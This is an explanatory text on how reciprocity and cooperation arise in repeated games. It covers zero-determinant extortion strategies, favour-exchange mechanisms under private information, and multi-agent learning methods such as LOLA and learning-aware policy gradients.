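Tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift are all memory-one strategies, which set the chance of cooperating from the outcome of the last round only. Although this class was well studied, Press and Dyson (2012) surprised the field by showing, in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, that some memory-one strategies let a player force a fixed linear relation between its own long-run payoff and its partner's, whatever the partner does. They called these zero-determinant strategies because a determinant becomes zero in the proof.

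An example with the running payoffs shows how this works. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 after cooperating alone, 0.5 after defecting alone, and never after mutual defection. Over a long game, it has to switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back. Write CC, CD and DC for the shares of rounds with each outcome, with the agent's move first. The agent stops cooperating after 20% of the CC rounds and 70% of the CD rounds, and starts again after 50% of the DC rounds. Therefore

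0.2 CC + 0.7 CD = 0.5 DC.

The agent's average payoff is 2CC − CD + 3DC, and the partner's is 2CC + 3CD − DC. Twice the partner's payoff minus the agent's is 2CC + 7CD − 5DC. This is ten times the difference between the left and right sides of the equation, which is zero. So the agent earns exactly twice as much as its partner, even if the partner has a longer memory or knows exactly what the agent is doing.

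This is extortion, because the partner can raise its own payoff only by raising the agent's twice as much. The partner does best by cooperating every round, which earns it 1.14 a round and the agent 2.29. Mutual cooperation would earn each of them 2.

A generous zero-determinant strategy, by contrast, makes the two players' payoffs equal at mutual cooperation and gives the agent more of the loss whenever the pair falls short of that. If the agent cooperates with probability 1 after mutual cooperation, 0.5 after cooperating alone, 0.7 after defecting alone and 0.2 after mutual defection, its average payoff always falls short of 2, the payoff from mutual cooperation, by twice as much as its partner's does. The table gives the average payoffs of both strategies, with the agent's first.

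| Partner's behaviour | Extortionate agent | Generous agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 2.29, 1.14 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| **Cooperates at random half the time** | 1.14, 0.57 | 0.86, 1.43 |
| **Always defects** | 0.00, 0.00 | −0.29, 0.86 |

Always cooperating is the partner's best response to both strategies. A selfish agent could therefore learn to serve its partner perfectly in either case, although the partner's share would be very different between the two.

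Extortioners do badly against each other, though extortion looks unbeatable in a single pairing. If two extortioners each insist on twice the other's payoff, both can only get zero. The same happens when an extortioner meets tit-for-tat, which enforces equal payoffs. According to *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013), extortioners fail in evolving populations unless the population is very small. Selection replaces them with generous strategies, which extortioners can't displace. Extortion can still help break up a population of defectors, and two learners that try to extort each other during training may end up cooperating.

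Tournament results also favour generous strategies. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that zero-determinant strategies usually rank low because they try to exploit everyone and can't return to cooperation with strong partners. This explanation doesn't apply to generous zero-determinant strategies, one of which came first when Knight and colleagues added a set of strategies, including several zero-determinant ones, to Axelrod's second tournament. Generous tit-for-tat came third and plain tit-for-tat fourth.

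Human partners don't always give in to extortion. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an experiment by Hilbe and colleagues in which people played against extortionate or generous programs. They cooperated half as often with the extortionate programs, and the generous ones earned more. The paper suggests that the participants may not have had enough time to learn. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports a longer experiment in which participants knew they were playing a computer. Once they had learned, they cooperated at similar rates with both kinds of program, and the extortionate ones earned more. Time may not be the whole explanation, because people who resent an unfair split from another person may not mind one from a machine. An agent trained only on its own payoff has no such resentment to make it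 resist extortion, so we should expect it to behave more like the people in the longer experiment.

### Partners and rivals

The theory behind zero-determinant strategies also led to a clearer way of classifying all other strategies. A *partner* strategy, in the technical sense, meets two conditions. First, two players who both use it each earn the full payoff of mutual cooperation, which is 2 in the running example. Second, an opponent can never earn more than 2, and can earn 2 only if the strategy's user does too. A *rival* strategy never earns less than its opponent, whatever strategy the opponent uses.

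When the other player uses a partner strategy, an agent can get the most for itself only if that player also gets the full value of cooperation. Game theory thus identifies a precise case in which respecting another agent's interests is also the best policy for oneself.

If players are patient enough, grim trigger, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift are all partner strategies, and so is generous tit-for-tat if its forgiveness stays below the limit. Tit-for-two-tats isn't a partner strategy, and neither is always cooperating, because a defector earns 3 against it. Rival strategies include constant defection and extortion. An agent does best against a constant defector by defecting, but it does best against an extortioner by cooperating fully, even though it then earns only half as much as the extortioner. So an agent's cooperation doesn't prove that its partner is using a fair rule.

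If there is any chance of the game ending, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival, because a partner must never be the first to defect but a rival must never be the first to cooperate. A rival that cooperated first would risk the other player taking the benefit and the game then ending. Without discounting or mistakes, a first-round loss doesn't matter, and tit-for-tat is both a partner and a rival.

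Longer memory makes the combination possible even when players make mistakes. In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) searched exhaustively for such "friendly rivals" and singled out one they call CAPRI, which follows five rules: cooperate, accept punishment for its own mistakes, punish the other player's mistakes, return to cooperation afterwards, and defect in any other situation. It performed very well across a wide range of simulated conditions. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2023) notes that no memory-one strategy is a friendly rival.

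Partners and rivals are a very small fraction of all possible strategies, but Martin Nowak told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that evolution "always leads to one or the other". Large populations, long games and a high benefit relative to the cost favour partners. Small populations favour rivals, because a player in a small group can get ahead by lowering the others' payoffs. For example, if only two agents compete for a place in the next generation, a cooperator facing a defector earns −1 and is outscored by the defector's 3, while a defector facing another defector ties at 0. A training scheme that keeps the best of a few agents may reward rivalry in the same way, even if the game rewards cooperation.

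### Which rules can displace which

A rule that works well when everyone uses it may still allow other rules to spread. The table shows what a single newcomer earns per round when everyone else uses the same rule as each other. It assumes the running example, a long game without discounting, a 1% chance that any move goes wrong, and generous tit-for-tat with q = 0.6. The newcomer's rule can spread if it earns more than the residents earn with each other.

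| Residents | Residents' own payoff | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 0.02 | – | 0.01 | −0.57 | −0.47 | −0.96 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1.00 | 0.05 | – | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| **Generous tit-for-tat** | 1.97 | 1.80 | 1.96 | – | 1.95 | 1.97 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 1.94 | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.75 | – | 0.51 |
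| **Always cooperate** | 1.98 | 2.96 | 1.99 | 1.98 | 2.47 | – |

In a population of defectors, no single newcomer earns more than the defectors do, but tit-for-tat comes very close, and it earns far more when it meets another tit-for-tat player. It starts to spread once about 1% of the population uses it, whereas win-stay, lose-shift would need about 52% and generous tit-for-tat 78%. Tit-for-tat is therefore good at getting cooperation started, but it is easily replaced afterwards, because more forgiving rules earn almost twice as much against tit-for-tat players as tit-for-tat players earn against each other.

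A population of generous tit-for-tat players resists defectors, but players that always cooperate earn more in it, though only by about 0.001 a round. If these unconditional cooperators drift up to around 15% of the population, defectors can invade. Nowak blamed this slide into leniency for the failure of cooperative populations.

Win-stay, lose-shift resists all four of the other strategies in the table. It serves a responsive partner almost perfectly, but it exploits one that never retaliates. If it defects by mistake against a player that always cooperates, it earns 3 and keeps defecting until another mistake brings it back to cooperation. It therefore ends up defecting half the time against unconditional cooperators, which prevents them from spreading.

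Without mistakes, no rule is stable against every invader. In a population of tit-for-tat players, those that always cooperate behave exactly like the rest, so selection can't keep them out. Once they make up more than two thirds of the population, defectors do better than either type. Constant defection has a similar weakness, because a variant of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection does just as well among defectors. If that variant becomes common by chance, cooperators can profit because it reciprocates cooperation.

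Mistakes can close these gaps, because they expose differences between rules that otherwise behave alike. But a rule that keeps out single newcomers can still lose to a large enough group of them, as constant defection does to tit-for-tat. A rule can also defend itself by treating its own kind differently. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, studied 164 strategies in evolving populations and found that those that best resisted invasion recognised each other by a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves. The best invaders did not need a handshake, and their developers had trained them just to maximise their total payoff.

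## Letting agents find out what their partners want

Tit-for-tat and its rivals all react to whether the partner cooperated. An agent in the donation game can see this directly, because one of the two moves always helps the other player. In most environments, whether a move helps depends on what the partner wants, which the agent may not know. For example, if one agent fetches fruit for another, bringing pears helps a partner that likes pears but is wasted effort if the partner wanted apples.

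### When a favour can miss

Suppose that an agent can still pay c to do its partner a favour, but the favour matches what the partner wants only with probability p, and is otherwise worthless. Suppose also that each agent can see whether the other made the effort. Two agents that keep trying earn pb − c a round on average. If one of them stops, it earns pb this round, because the partner's favour still arrives, and nothing afterwards if the partner uses grim trigger. The calculation is the same as before with pb in place of b, so serving the partner pays if

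δ ≥ c/(pb).

With c = 1 and b = 3, the threshold is 1/3 at perfect accuracy and 2/3 at p = 0.5. At p = 1/3, a favour gives its recipient an average benefit of 1, which equals the giver's loss. At or below this accuracy, mutual service leaves neither agent better off, however patient they are.

An agent that guesses which of three equally likely fruits its partner wants is right 1/3 of the time, so three kinds of fruit are enough to remove the incentive to reciprocate if tastes change every round. If tastes stay fixed and each partner shows whether it is pleased, the agents can use elimination to find the right fruit by the third round. At δ = 0.9, the relationship is then worth 17.1 to each agent on average. If they told each other their tastes in advance, it would be worth 20, which is 2.9 more.

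An agent's incentive to serve its partner depends on how accurately the partner serves it. Its own accuracy matters to it only because a badly served partner will leave. For example, if a third of the agent's favours match what the partner wants, the partner does best to withdraw, even if all of the partner's favours match what the agent wants. At δ = 0.9, an agent that could keep the partner by learning its tastes perfectly should be willing to give up a payoff of up to 20 to learn them. Agents can also exchange information. *Strategic Information Exchange* (2010) studies repeated games in which each player privately knows something of value to the other. As the players become more patient, they can reach in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each at least what it could secure alone.

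If partners reward effort whatever the result, as assumed so far, an agent has no reason to find out what its partner wants, and may do just as well by only appearing to try. Rewarding results gives it a reason, but also punishes sincere attempts that fail. Suppose p is 0.8 and both agents withdraw for good after either one's first failure. Compared with rewarding effort, the threshold for δ rises from 0.42 to 0.65, and at δ = 0.9 the value of the relationship falls from 14 to 3.3. Forgiving rules can recover part of this loss, as they do with accidental defections.

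### Keeping count of favours

Agents may also be unsure whether a partner was able to help. In a model that Möbius introduced in 2001, opportunities to do a favour arrive at random, and only the player who has one knows about it. Olszewski and Safronov (2018), in *Efficient cooperation by exchanging favors*, analyse a version played in rounds. In each round, at most one player receives a dollar. The recipient can keep it or pass it to the other player, to whom it is worth more. Grim trigger no longer works as it did, because the partner can't tell an agent that kept its dollar from one that never received any.

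The players can discourage each other from hiding opportunities to do favours by keeping a running balance. Each starts with the same number of imaginary chips, and whoever receives a favour hands over one chip. A player with no chips left gets no more favours until it has done one. A player that hides an opportunity forgoes a chip it could have exchanged for a favour later.

The balance drifts up and down at random, and in the long run every possible division of the chips is equally common. If the agents start with one chip each, an agent has none, one or both a third of the time each. When one agent has run out, the other does it no favours. More chips make this rarer, but agents can't use a thousand. A chip is valuable because it delays its holder running out. An agent that already has many would spend an extra one only after a long series of favours from its partner, so it would rather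 keep the dollar than earn another chip.

The table applies their model to the running example, where a dollar is worth 3 to the other player and each player receives a dollar in a quarter of rounds.

| Chips in play | Lowest δ at which giving pays | Worthwhile favours that go undone |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.67 | 1/2 |
| **2** | 0.88 | 1/3 |
| **4** | 0.96 | 1/5 |
| **8** | 0.99 | 1/9 |

If both players could see who had the dollar, they could exchange every favour at any δ above 0.67. At δ = 0.9, they lose a third of the favours when this information is hidden.

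Olszewski and Safronov prove that the loss disappears as δ approaches 1. Their proof covers two players in symmetric positions, each with two possible private states, such as having a dollar or not. With more than two states, simple chips can fall well short of efficiency even when the players are very patient.

Less patient players can do better by relaxing the rule of one chip per favour. Hauser and Hopenhayn (2008), in *Trading Favors*, let the number of chips exchanged for a favour depend on the current balance and let debts shrink or grow over time. In the best equilibria, a player gives up fewer chips for a favour the more they are owed, and a debtor's position improves while no favours are done. Guo and Hörner (2015), in *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money*, report that Hauser and Hopenhayn's calculations show that counting every favour equally can reduce the surplus by up to 30%.

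Gradually forgiving a debt gives the creditor a reason to keep helping. In *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships*, Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell (2013) found an equilibrium in which the favour owed gets smaller after every round without a favour. If the creditor hides an opportunity to help, the round looks like one in which neither player could help, and the creditor's claim shrinks. They also consider punishing both players after a round without a favour. This works well if someone can nearly always help, because innocent players then rarely suffer. It can't support any cooperation if both players are often unable to help and their investments in each other often fail.

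People seem to keep track of the balance of favours only some of the time. *Favor Exchange with Private Costs* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which two players could each do the other a favour in every round. The cost was either low or high, and only the giver knew which. A favour created a net gain only if the cost was low. Participants reached 63% on an index of efficiency. Two simple strategies, never helping and helping whenever the cost was low, accounted for more than 61% of the data in every version of the experiment, while strategies that tracked the balance accounted for 10% to 30%. Displaying the balance on the screen raised the share of participants who used such strategies by around 10%, although they could already see the full history. A designer can easily try the same thing by adding the net balance to what the agents observe.

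### Overstated wants

A partner may also lie about how much it needs something. In Guo and Hörner's example, hospital patients appreciate a nurse's time whether or not their condition calls for it. Nurses who answer every alarm have no time left for serious cases, but if they ignore alarms, a patient in danger may get no help.

Suppose that helping lowers the agent's payoff by 1. It raises the partner's payoff by 3 when the partner's need is great and by 0.5 when the need is slight, and the two cases are equally likely. The agent should help only when the need is great, but the partner gains from help either way and so always claims a great need. If the agent believes every claim, the pair loses a quarter of the possible joint gain.

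Limiting the number of claims gives the partner a reason to be honest. A partner with one claim left gains 0.5 by using it on a slight need, but saving it for the next great need is worth about 2.5 at δ = 0.9. Chips limit exaggeration in the same way, since every favour received uses one up.

Guo and Hörner worked out the best policy for a planner who can't charge money, never learns the partner's true need, and can commit to rules in advance. The policy gives the partner a budget of units of help that it can take without justifying its need. Taking a unit reduces the budget by one, and declining one also changes the budget but doesn't always raise it. At first the partner gets help exactly when it should, but the policy becomes less efficient over time because the budget eventually reaches one of two extremes, after which the partner gets help in every round or never again, whatever it needs.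 The policy also works less well when needs change slowly, presumably because a partner with a slight need today expects slight needs for a while and has less use for the units it saves.

Agents that can leave the relationship face a further limit. Caro Burnett and Carrasco's *Outside Options and the Limiting Distribution of Power in Repeated Decision Taking* studies two agents who repeatedly make a joint decision, each privately knowing which action it prefers that time. If both must always prefer staying to leaving, no scheme brings them close to efficiency, however patient they are. An agent that gets its way today has to give way later, and the option to leave limits how much it will concede.

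Some reports of preferences don't need to be checked. If providing apples takes the agent as much effort as providing pears, its partner gains nothing by asking for the one it wants less. The partner has a motive to lie when some requests take the agent more effort than others, or when its answer affects how much it gets in total. In many environments, a designer can therefore let agents simply state *which* favour they want, and reserve budgets for claims about *how much* they want it.

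### Doing what the partner would have agreed to

Agents can sometimes work out what to do for each other without asking. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* explains this by virtual bargaining, in which people do what they would have agreed to if they had explicitly bargained, provided both know what the agreement would have been. The two people carrying a table are an example.

Knowing what their partners want could help agents choose among the many equilibria that the folk theorem allows. In the donation game, two agents in equal positions would presumably agree to cooperate every round, rather than have one give twice as often as the other. They can then start cooperating without first negotiating or finding the arrangement by trial and error.

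But an imagined agreement reflects bargaining power as well as preferences. Suppose two agents can divide a benefit of 4, and bargaining splits equally whatever they gain over having no deal. If both would get 0 without a deal, they take 2 each. If one can punish the other for refusing, so that the other would get −2 without a deal, the total gain from a deal rises to 6, and the punisher takes 3 while the other takes 1. As with the despot and the servant, both agents correctly predict the same agreement, even though it favours the one who can punish.

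Virtual bargaining also requires each agent to know the other's preferences, and to know that its own are known to the other. When agents lack this knowledge, talking is an obvious remedy. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and not binding. An algorithm called S# (pronounced "S sharp") provided an early test of cheap talk between people and machines. In experiments published in 2018, its developers first compared 25 existing algorithms in repeated games. The best of them, S++, cooperated well with copies of itself, but when it played with people, both players cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. People didn't cooperate consistently with one another either.

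S# is a version of S++ that can also send and interpret messages from a fixed list before each round. Its developers tested it in three studies, with 220 participants and 472 repeated games. In the last study, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two S# players cooperated more than either of those pairings. S# based its promises on what it was about to do, so it usually kept them, and it rarely abandoned cooperation once established. Many of the human players broke promises or defected after a run of cooperation, and almost always earned less as a result.

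These were games of perfect information. The messages helped players settle on a plan and trust each other to follow it, but no player had to discover what the other wanted. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how players coordinate than about how they learn each other's hidden preferences.

### Long relationships with private utilities

*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) illustrates the problem of hidden preferences with an imagined manager, Alice, who spends weeks teaching an AI assistant how her team works. The assistant keeps sending curt messages and ignoring colleagues' constraints when it assigns tasks. Her colleagues stop mentioning their constraints, the assistant never asks, and Alice gives up on it. An assistant trained on conversations between people might never have seen colleagues withhold information in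 this way, and so might not have learned to ask.

In the formal model, two agents play the same game for a fixed number of rounds. Each has a private type, which determines its payoff from every combination of actions. A type could also include how much an agent cares about others, which some designers deliberately leave uncertain during training. The AI agent has records of games between members of a population, including the players' types. It must then work with a new member whose type it doesn't know.

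The model makes two assumptions about this population:

- *Consistency.* Over the whole interaction, each member does nearly as well as it would have done by choosing the best single action and repeating it against the moves its partner actually made.
- *Compatibility.* Any two members very probably each earn nearly as much as they would in some equilibrium of the single round that no other equilibrium improves on for both.

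Neither consistency nor compatibility is enough alone. Consistent agents can settle into habits that are bad for both of them, and may have no reason to reveal their types. Compatible agents may punish a stranger's first mistake for the rest of the game, so a newcomer would have to imitate them perfectly. Even under both assumptions, an agent needs data to cooperate. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) describes populations whose members reveal their types through a handshake, coded in their opening moves. An outsider can't guess the code, because with two actions a ten-round handshake can take more than a million forms.

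Çelikok and colleagues propose that the AI agent begin by imitating a member of the population until it and its partner have settled on a good way of working together. The agent then commits to a fixed pattern of play, calculated so that the partner's best response earns the partner at least as much as it was already getting. A consistent partner will adapt to this pattern. They call this coercing the partner, although the aim is to benefit it. They measure success by altruistic regret, which is how far the partner falls short of what it would earn in the acceptable equilibrium that is worst for it.

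This shortfall has a proven upper limit, which depends on how closely the population meets the two assumptions and how well the agent has learned to imitate the opening. The data needed for imitation grows exponentially with the number of rounds imitated, because the right move can depend on everything that happened in earlier rounds. With two actions, the relevant factor in the bound is 4,096 for an opening of five rounds and about 5 × 10³⁰ for a whole interaction of fifty.

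This is why they doubt that imitation, including fine-tuning on human conversations, is the best objective for training such assistants. An imitator must reproduce human behaviour throughout a long relationship, and a small error can lead people to react in ways that its training data doesn't cover. An agent trained to serve its partner needs to imitate people only until it has learned enough to serve that partner. The argument is mathematical, and neither paper tests it on a language model or on people.

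The guarantee also doesn't cover favours that lower the giver's own payoff. Loftin and colleagues point out that in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only outcome that satisfies consistency for both players. In the donation game, the agent could therefore fully meet the standard while its partner earned 0. Reciprocators don't belong to the population the theorem describes. A tit-for-tat player that meets a steady cooperator earns 2 a round, when defecting against the same moves would have earned 3. It does badly by the definition of consistency, which holds the partner's moves fixed and doesn't account for how the partner would have responded to a defection.

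## Getting learning agents to reach reciprocity

Most reinforcement learning algorithms overlook a partner's response in a related way. A naive learner improves its own reward as if the other agents were a fixed part of the environment. It can learn that its partner currently responds to defection with defection, but it doesn't account for the partner also learning, or for how its own behaviour affects what the partner learns. In the donation game, this usually prevents cooperation, even when δ is far above the threshold.

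### Why naive learners end up defecting

Suppose each agent cooperates with probability x if its partner cooperated in the last round, and with probability y if its partner defected. The difference r = x − y measures how responsive the agent is. Tit-for-tat has r = 1, and an agent that ignores its partner has r = 0.

In a long game without discounting, each extra act of cooperation costs the agent c and raises the partner's chance of cooperating next by the partner's r. So cooperating more often raises the agent's payoff only if br is greater than c. With c = 1 and b = 3, the partner's responsiveness has to exceed 1/3. (With discounting the condition is δbr > c, which requires 0.37 at δ = 0.9. The limit on forgiveness in generous tit-for-tat is the same condition, since that rule has r = 1 − q.)

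A policy-gradient algorithm changes each probability in proportion to its effect on the agent's expected payoff V. Here those effects are

∂V₁/∂x₁ = (br₂ − c) · s₂/(1 − r₁r₂)

∂V₁/∂y₁ = (br₂ − c) · (1 − s₂)/(1 − r₁r₂)

where 1 stands for the agent, 2 for its partner, and s₂ for the share of rounds in which the partner cooperates. Only the factor br₂ − c can be negative. Both probabilities therefore rise when the partner's responsiveness is above 1/3 and fall when it is below.

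An untrained policy is roughly random, so x and y both start near 0.5 and r starts near 0. The table shows two such agents as each takes small steps along its own gradient.

| | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of cooperating after cooperation (x)** | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| **Chance of cooperating after defection (y)** | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Responsiveness (r)** | 0 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
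| **Rounds in which each cooperates** | 50% | 27% | 0% |
| **Payoff per round** | 1 | 0.55 | 0 |

Responsiveness does grow, because defection becomes more common and the agents adjust y faster than x. But it stops at 0.29, just below the 1/3 needed to reverse both gradients. By then neither agent ever cooperates, so x no longer has any effect and training stops changing it.

Two agents that start with x = 0.9 and y = 0.1 also cooperate in half of all rounds at first, but their responsiveness is 0.8, and the same algorithm takes them to full cooperation. Naive learning can thus preserve existing reciprocity, but it rarely creates any. This is because, in the formulas, an agent's own responsiveness affects its payoff only through how often that agent cooperates. Retaliating would benefit the agent by teaching the partner to cooperate, but the gradient omits this benefit because it treats the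 partner's x and y as constants.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) saw the same result in 50 training runs with naive learners and a discount factor of 0.96. They used the payoffs of a donation game with c = 1 and b = 2, minus 2 points a round. With those 2 points added back, full cooperation earns 1 point a round, but the naive pairs earned only 0.02.

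### Learning-aware agents and LOLA

Foerster and colleagues proposed a remedy that became known as LOLA, after the paper's title. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take one naive learning step, and maximises the payoff it will get after that step. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' parameters (x and y in the example above) and η is the size of the partner's step, the LOLA agent changes its own parameters in proportion to

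∇θ₁V₁ + η (∇θ₂V₁)ᵀ ∇θ₁∇θ₂V₂.

The term before the plus sign is the naive gradient. The rest multiplies how much the agent's payoff depends on the partner's policy by how much the agent's policy changes the partner's learning step.

At the starting point in the table, the naive gradient is −0.5 for both x and y. The partner's learning step is proportional to 3r₁ − 1, so the agent can shift it towards cooperation by becoming more responsive. Accounting for this effect adds 4.5η to the gradient for x and subtracts 4.5η from the gradient for y. If η is above 1/9, x rises while y falls, and the agent moves towards tit-for-tat.

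In the experiments, pairs of LOLA agents earned 0.94 a round. They played tit-for-tat with probability 0.81, while naive pairs did so with probability 0.21. Switching from naive learning to LOLA raised an agent's payoff from 0.01 to 0.72 against a naive partner and from 0.46 to 0.96 against a LOLA partner. Developers who build their agents separately would therefore each have a reason to switch.

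LOLA's main flaw is its fixed assumption that the partner learns by taking one plain gradient step of a known size. This is false if the partner also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent assumes that it can shape its partner's learning without having to adapt to being shaped. The same paper notes that LOLA can move agents away from points at which learning ought to settle. Even when one agent correctly assumed that its partner used LOLA, both earned less than two ordinary LOLA agents did. *LOQA* (2024) lists later repairs, such as a method that blends LOLA with a more stable variant.

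LOLA also needs the partner's parameters. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with and without them in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took every coin they could reach. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when they had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour.

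### Cooperation by way of extortion

An agent that can observe its partner learning doesn't need assumptions about how the partner learns. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method based on this idea, in which a learning-aware agent plays a long series of games against a naive learner that updates its policy after each batch of games. The learning-aware agent remembers earlier games and is trained to maximise its total reward over the whole series. If retaliating in the third game leads the partner to cooperate in the tenth, the reward from the tenth game reinforces the retaliation. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore train the agent without access to the partner's parameters or learning rule.

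A naive learner usually updates on a batch of many games played in parallel, so a single action in one game barely changes its policy, but that change affects every game in the next batch. The method therefore counts later rewards across the whole batch and gives less weight to reward from the game in progress. When Meulemans and colleagues left out this correction, the agents ended up defecting.

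They used the prisoner's dilemma to explain why awareness of a partner's learning leads to cooperation at all. Their account has three steps.

1. *A learning-aware agent extorts a naive learner.* It gets the partner to cooperate for the smaller share of the gains, even if its own training starts from constant defection.
2. *Two extorters push each other towards cooperation.* Each one's strategy rewards the other for cooperating more, so both learn to cooperate more, and the extortion gives way to a fair arrangement.
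3. *A mixed group keeps both pressures going.* Playing naive learners draws agents away from defection and towards extortion. Playing other learning-aware agents then draws them away from extortion and towards cooperation.

The extorters in the second step can change their strategies, and for each of them the most profitable change is to cooperate more. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that two extorters who each insist on twice the other's payoff both end up with nothing, because those extorters had fixed strategies.

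The third step proved necessary. Over 32 training runs, groups that mixed naive learners with learning-aware agents reached robust cooperation, even when everyone defected at the start. Groups of only learning-aware agents could not escape mutual defection. With no naive learners to watch, they never saw that retaliation can change what a partner does later.

This account also explains why two LOLA agents cooperate when they look a few of each other's learning steps ahead, but not when they look many steps ahead. With few steps, the partner each agent imagines stays close to the real one, which is another LOLA agent, so both pressures are present. With many steps, the imagined partner gradually becomes an ordinary naive learner, so each agent learns to extort, and they earn little together. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed this by training a new naive learner against one of the many-step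 LOLA policies, which extorted it.

They also tried a less abstract game, CleanUp-lite. Two agents earn reward by picking apples, which grow more slowly the dirtier a nearby river gets. Cleaning the river earns nothing, and either agent can "zap" the other to freeze it for a few steps. Learning-aware agents trained in a mixed group earned more with each other, shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped less than agents trained by earlier methods did. They left more of the cleaning to a naive partner, but that partner still earned more than it did with agents trained by the other methods.

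This is a somewhat uncomfortable way to get agents to fulfil each other's preferences. The agents treat each other fairly because they have practised on partners they could exploit, and they keep exploiting such partners afterwards. The designer also has to maintain two kinds of agent that learn at different speeds.

### A mixed pool without special machinery

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate naive learners with in-context learning, in which a network adapts to what it has seen so far in an episode without changing its weights. An agent that adapts to its partner within a game is in effect a fast naive learner. If its weights also change between games, it is a slow learner too, and it can learn to exploit the fast adaptation of others. One agent can then play both roles that Meulemans and colleagues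 had divided between two agents.

The agents played the donation game for 100 rounds, with c = 1 and b = 2. Each learning agent spent half its episodes with another learning agent and half with a fixed memory-one strategy, whose five probabilities of cooperating (one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the last round) were drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent had to work out which kind of partner it had from the partner's moves alone.

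The fixed strategies gave the learning agents a reason to find out what kind of partner they were facing. The agents did not learn to cooperate from the fixed strategies' example. Among random strategies that react only to the partner's last move, just one in eight is responsive enough to make cooperating worthwhile at these payoffs, so the best response to most of them is to defect.

Weis and colleagues trained agents in this pool with two algorithms. The first was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method in which each agent learns to improve its own reward. The second, which they introduced, trains a network to predict upcoming actions, observations and rewards. The agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and shifts its choices towards the actions that do better in the simulations. The network then retrains on the resulting games. With both algorithms, the learning agents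 came to cooperate with each other, on average over ten random seeds.

Two variations removed the cooperation:

- *No varied partners.* When learning agents met only each other, they ended in mutual defection. They had no reason to learn to adapt within a game.
- *Partners identified in advance.* The pool stayed mixed, but at the start of each game the agent received the exact probabilities of a fixed strategy, or a marker showing that its partner was another learner. These agents defected against each other too. They could look up the best response to a fixed strategy instead of working it out, so they again had little reason to adapt within a game.

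When Weis and colleagues removed the varied partners, they also changed the prediction-based algorithm's initial training data, so that run does not isolate the effect of the missing partners. The network normally trains first on 200,000 games between random memory-one strategies, which they replaced with games of purely random moves. However, the A2C agents had no such initial training and also collapsed without varied partners, so the missing partners probably do explain the result.

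Cooperation failed in this experiment when agents were told what kind of partner they had before it had done anything. This kind of identification differs from the recognition that reciprocity needs when partners meet only now and then, which means remembering how a particular partner has treated you. The agents could always do that within a game.

Weis and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism one stage at a time, using the prediction-based algorithm. They first trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify each strategy and settle on the best response within the episode. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting how it adapted within an episode. Finally, they trained two of these extorters against each other. Within each episode, each drew the other towards cooperation,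 and further training strengthened this shift until both cooperated.

The A2C version was less reliable. Its extorter earned more, about 1.25 a round against 0.9, but its strategy was complicated and irregular. When two A2C extorters trained together, they moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they then fell back into defection. This did not happen in the full mixed pool. A likely reason is that the random strategies keep giving agents practice in adapting to a partner, whereas two extorters training only with each other can lose the habit.

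The games always lasted exactly 100 rounds, so in theory agents should defect in the last round, then in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Weis and colleagues argue that networks as small as theirs treat 100 rounds much like an endless game, but a larger network might learn to count them.

### Building reciprocity into the learning rule

In the methods so far, agents discover reciprocity because it earns them more reward. A designer can also write it into the algorithm. (Other methods change what agents are rewarded for more broadly, for instance by giving them randomly drawn social preferences or a dislike of unfair outcomes.)

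**Advantage Alignment** changes how an agent learns from each action. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent expected. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replace it with

A₁(now) + βγ × (discounted sum of A₁ over past rounds) × A₂(now),

where A₁ is the agent's advantage, A₂ is its partner's, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the extra term. If the interaction has gone better than expected for the agent so far, the sum is positive, and training makes actions that benefit the partner more likely. If it has gone badly, the sum is negative, and training makes those same actions less likely.

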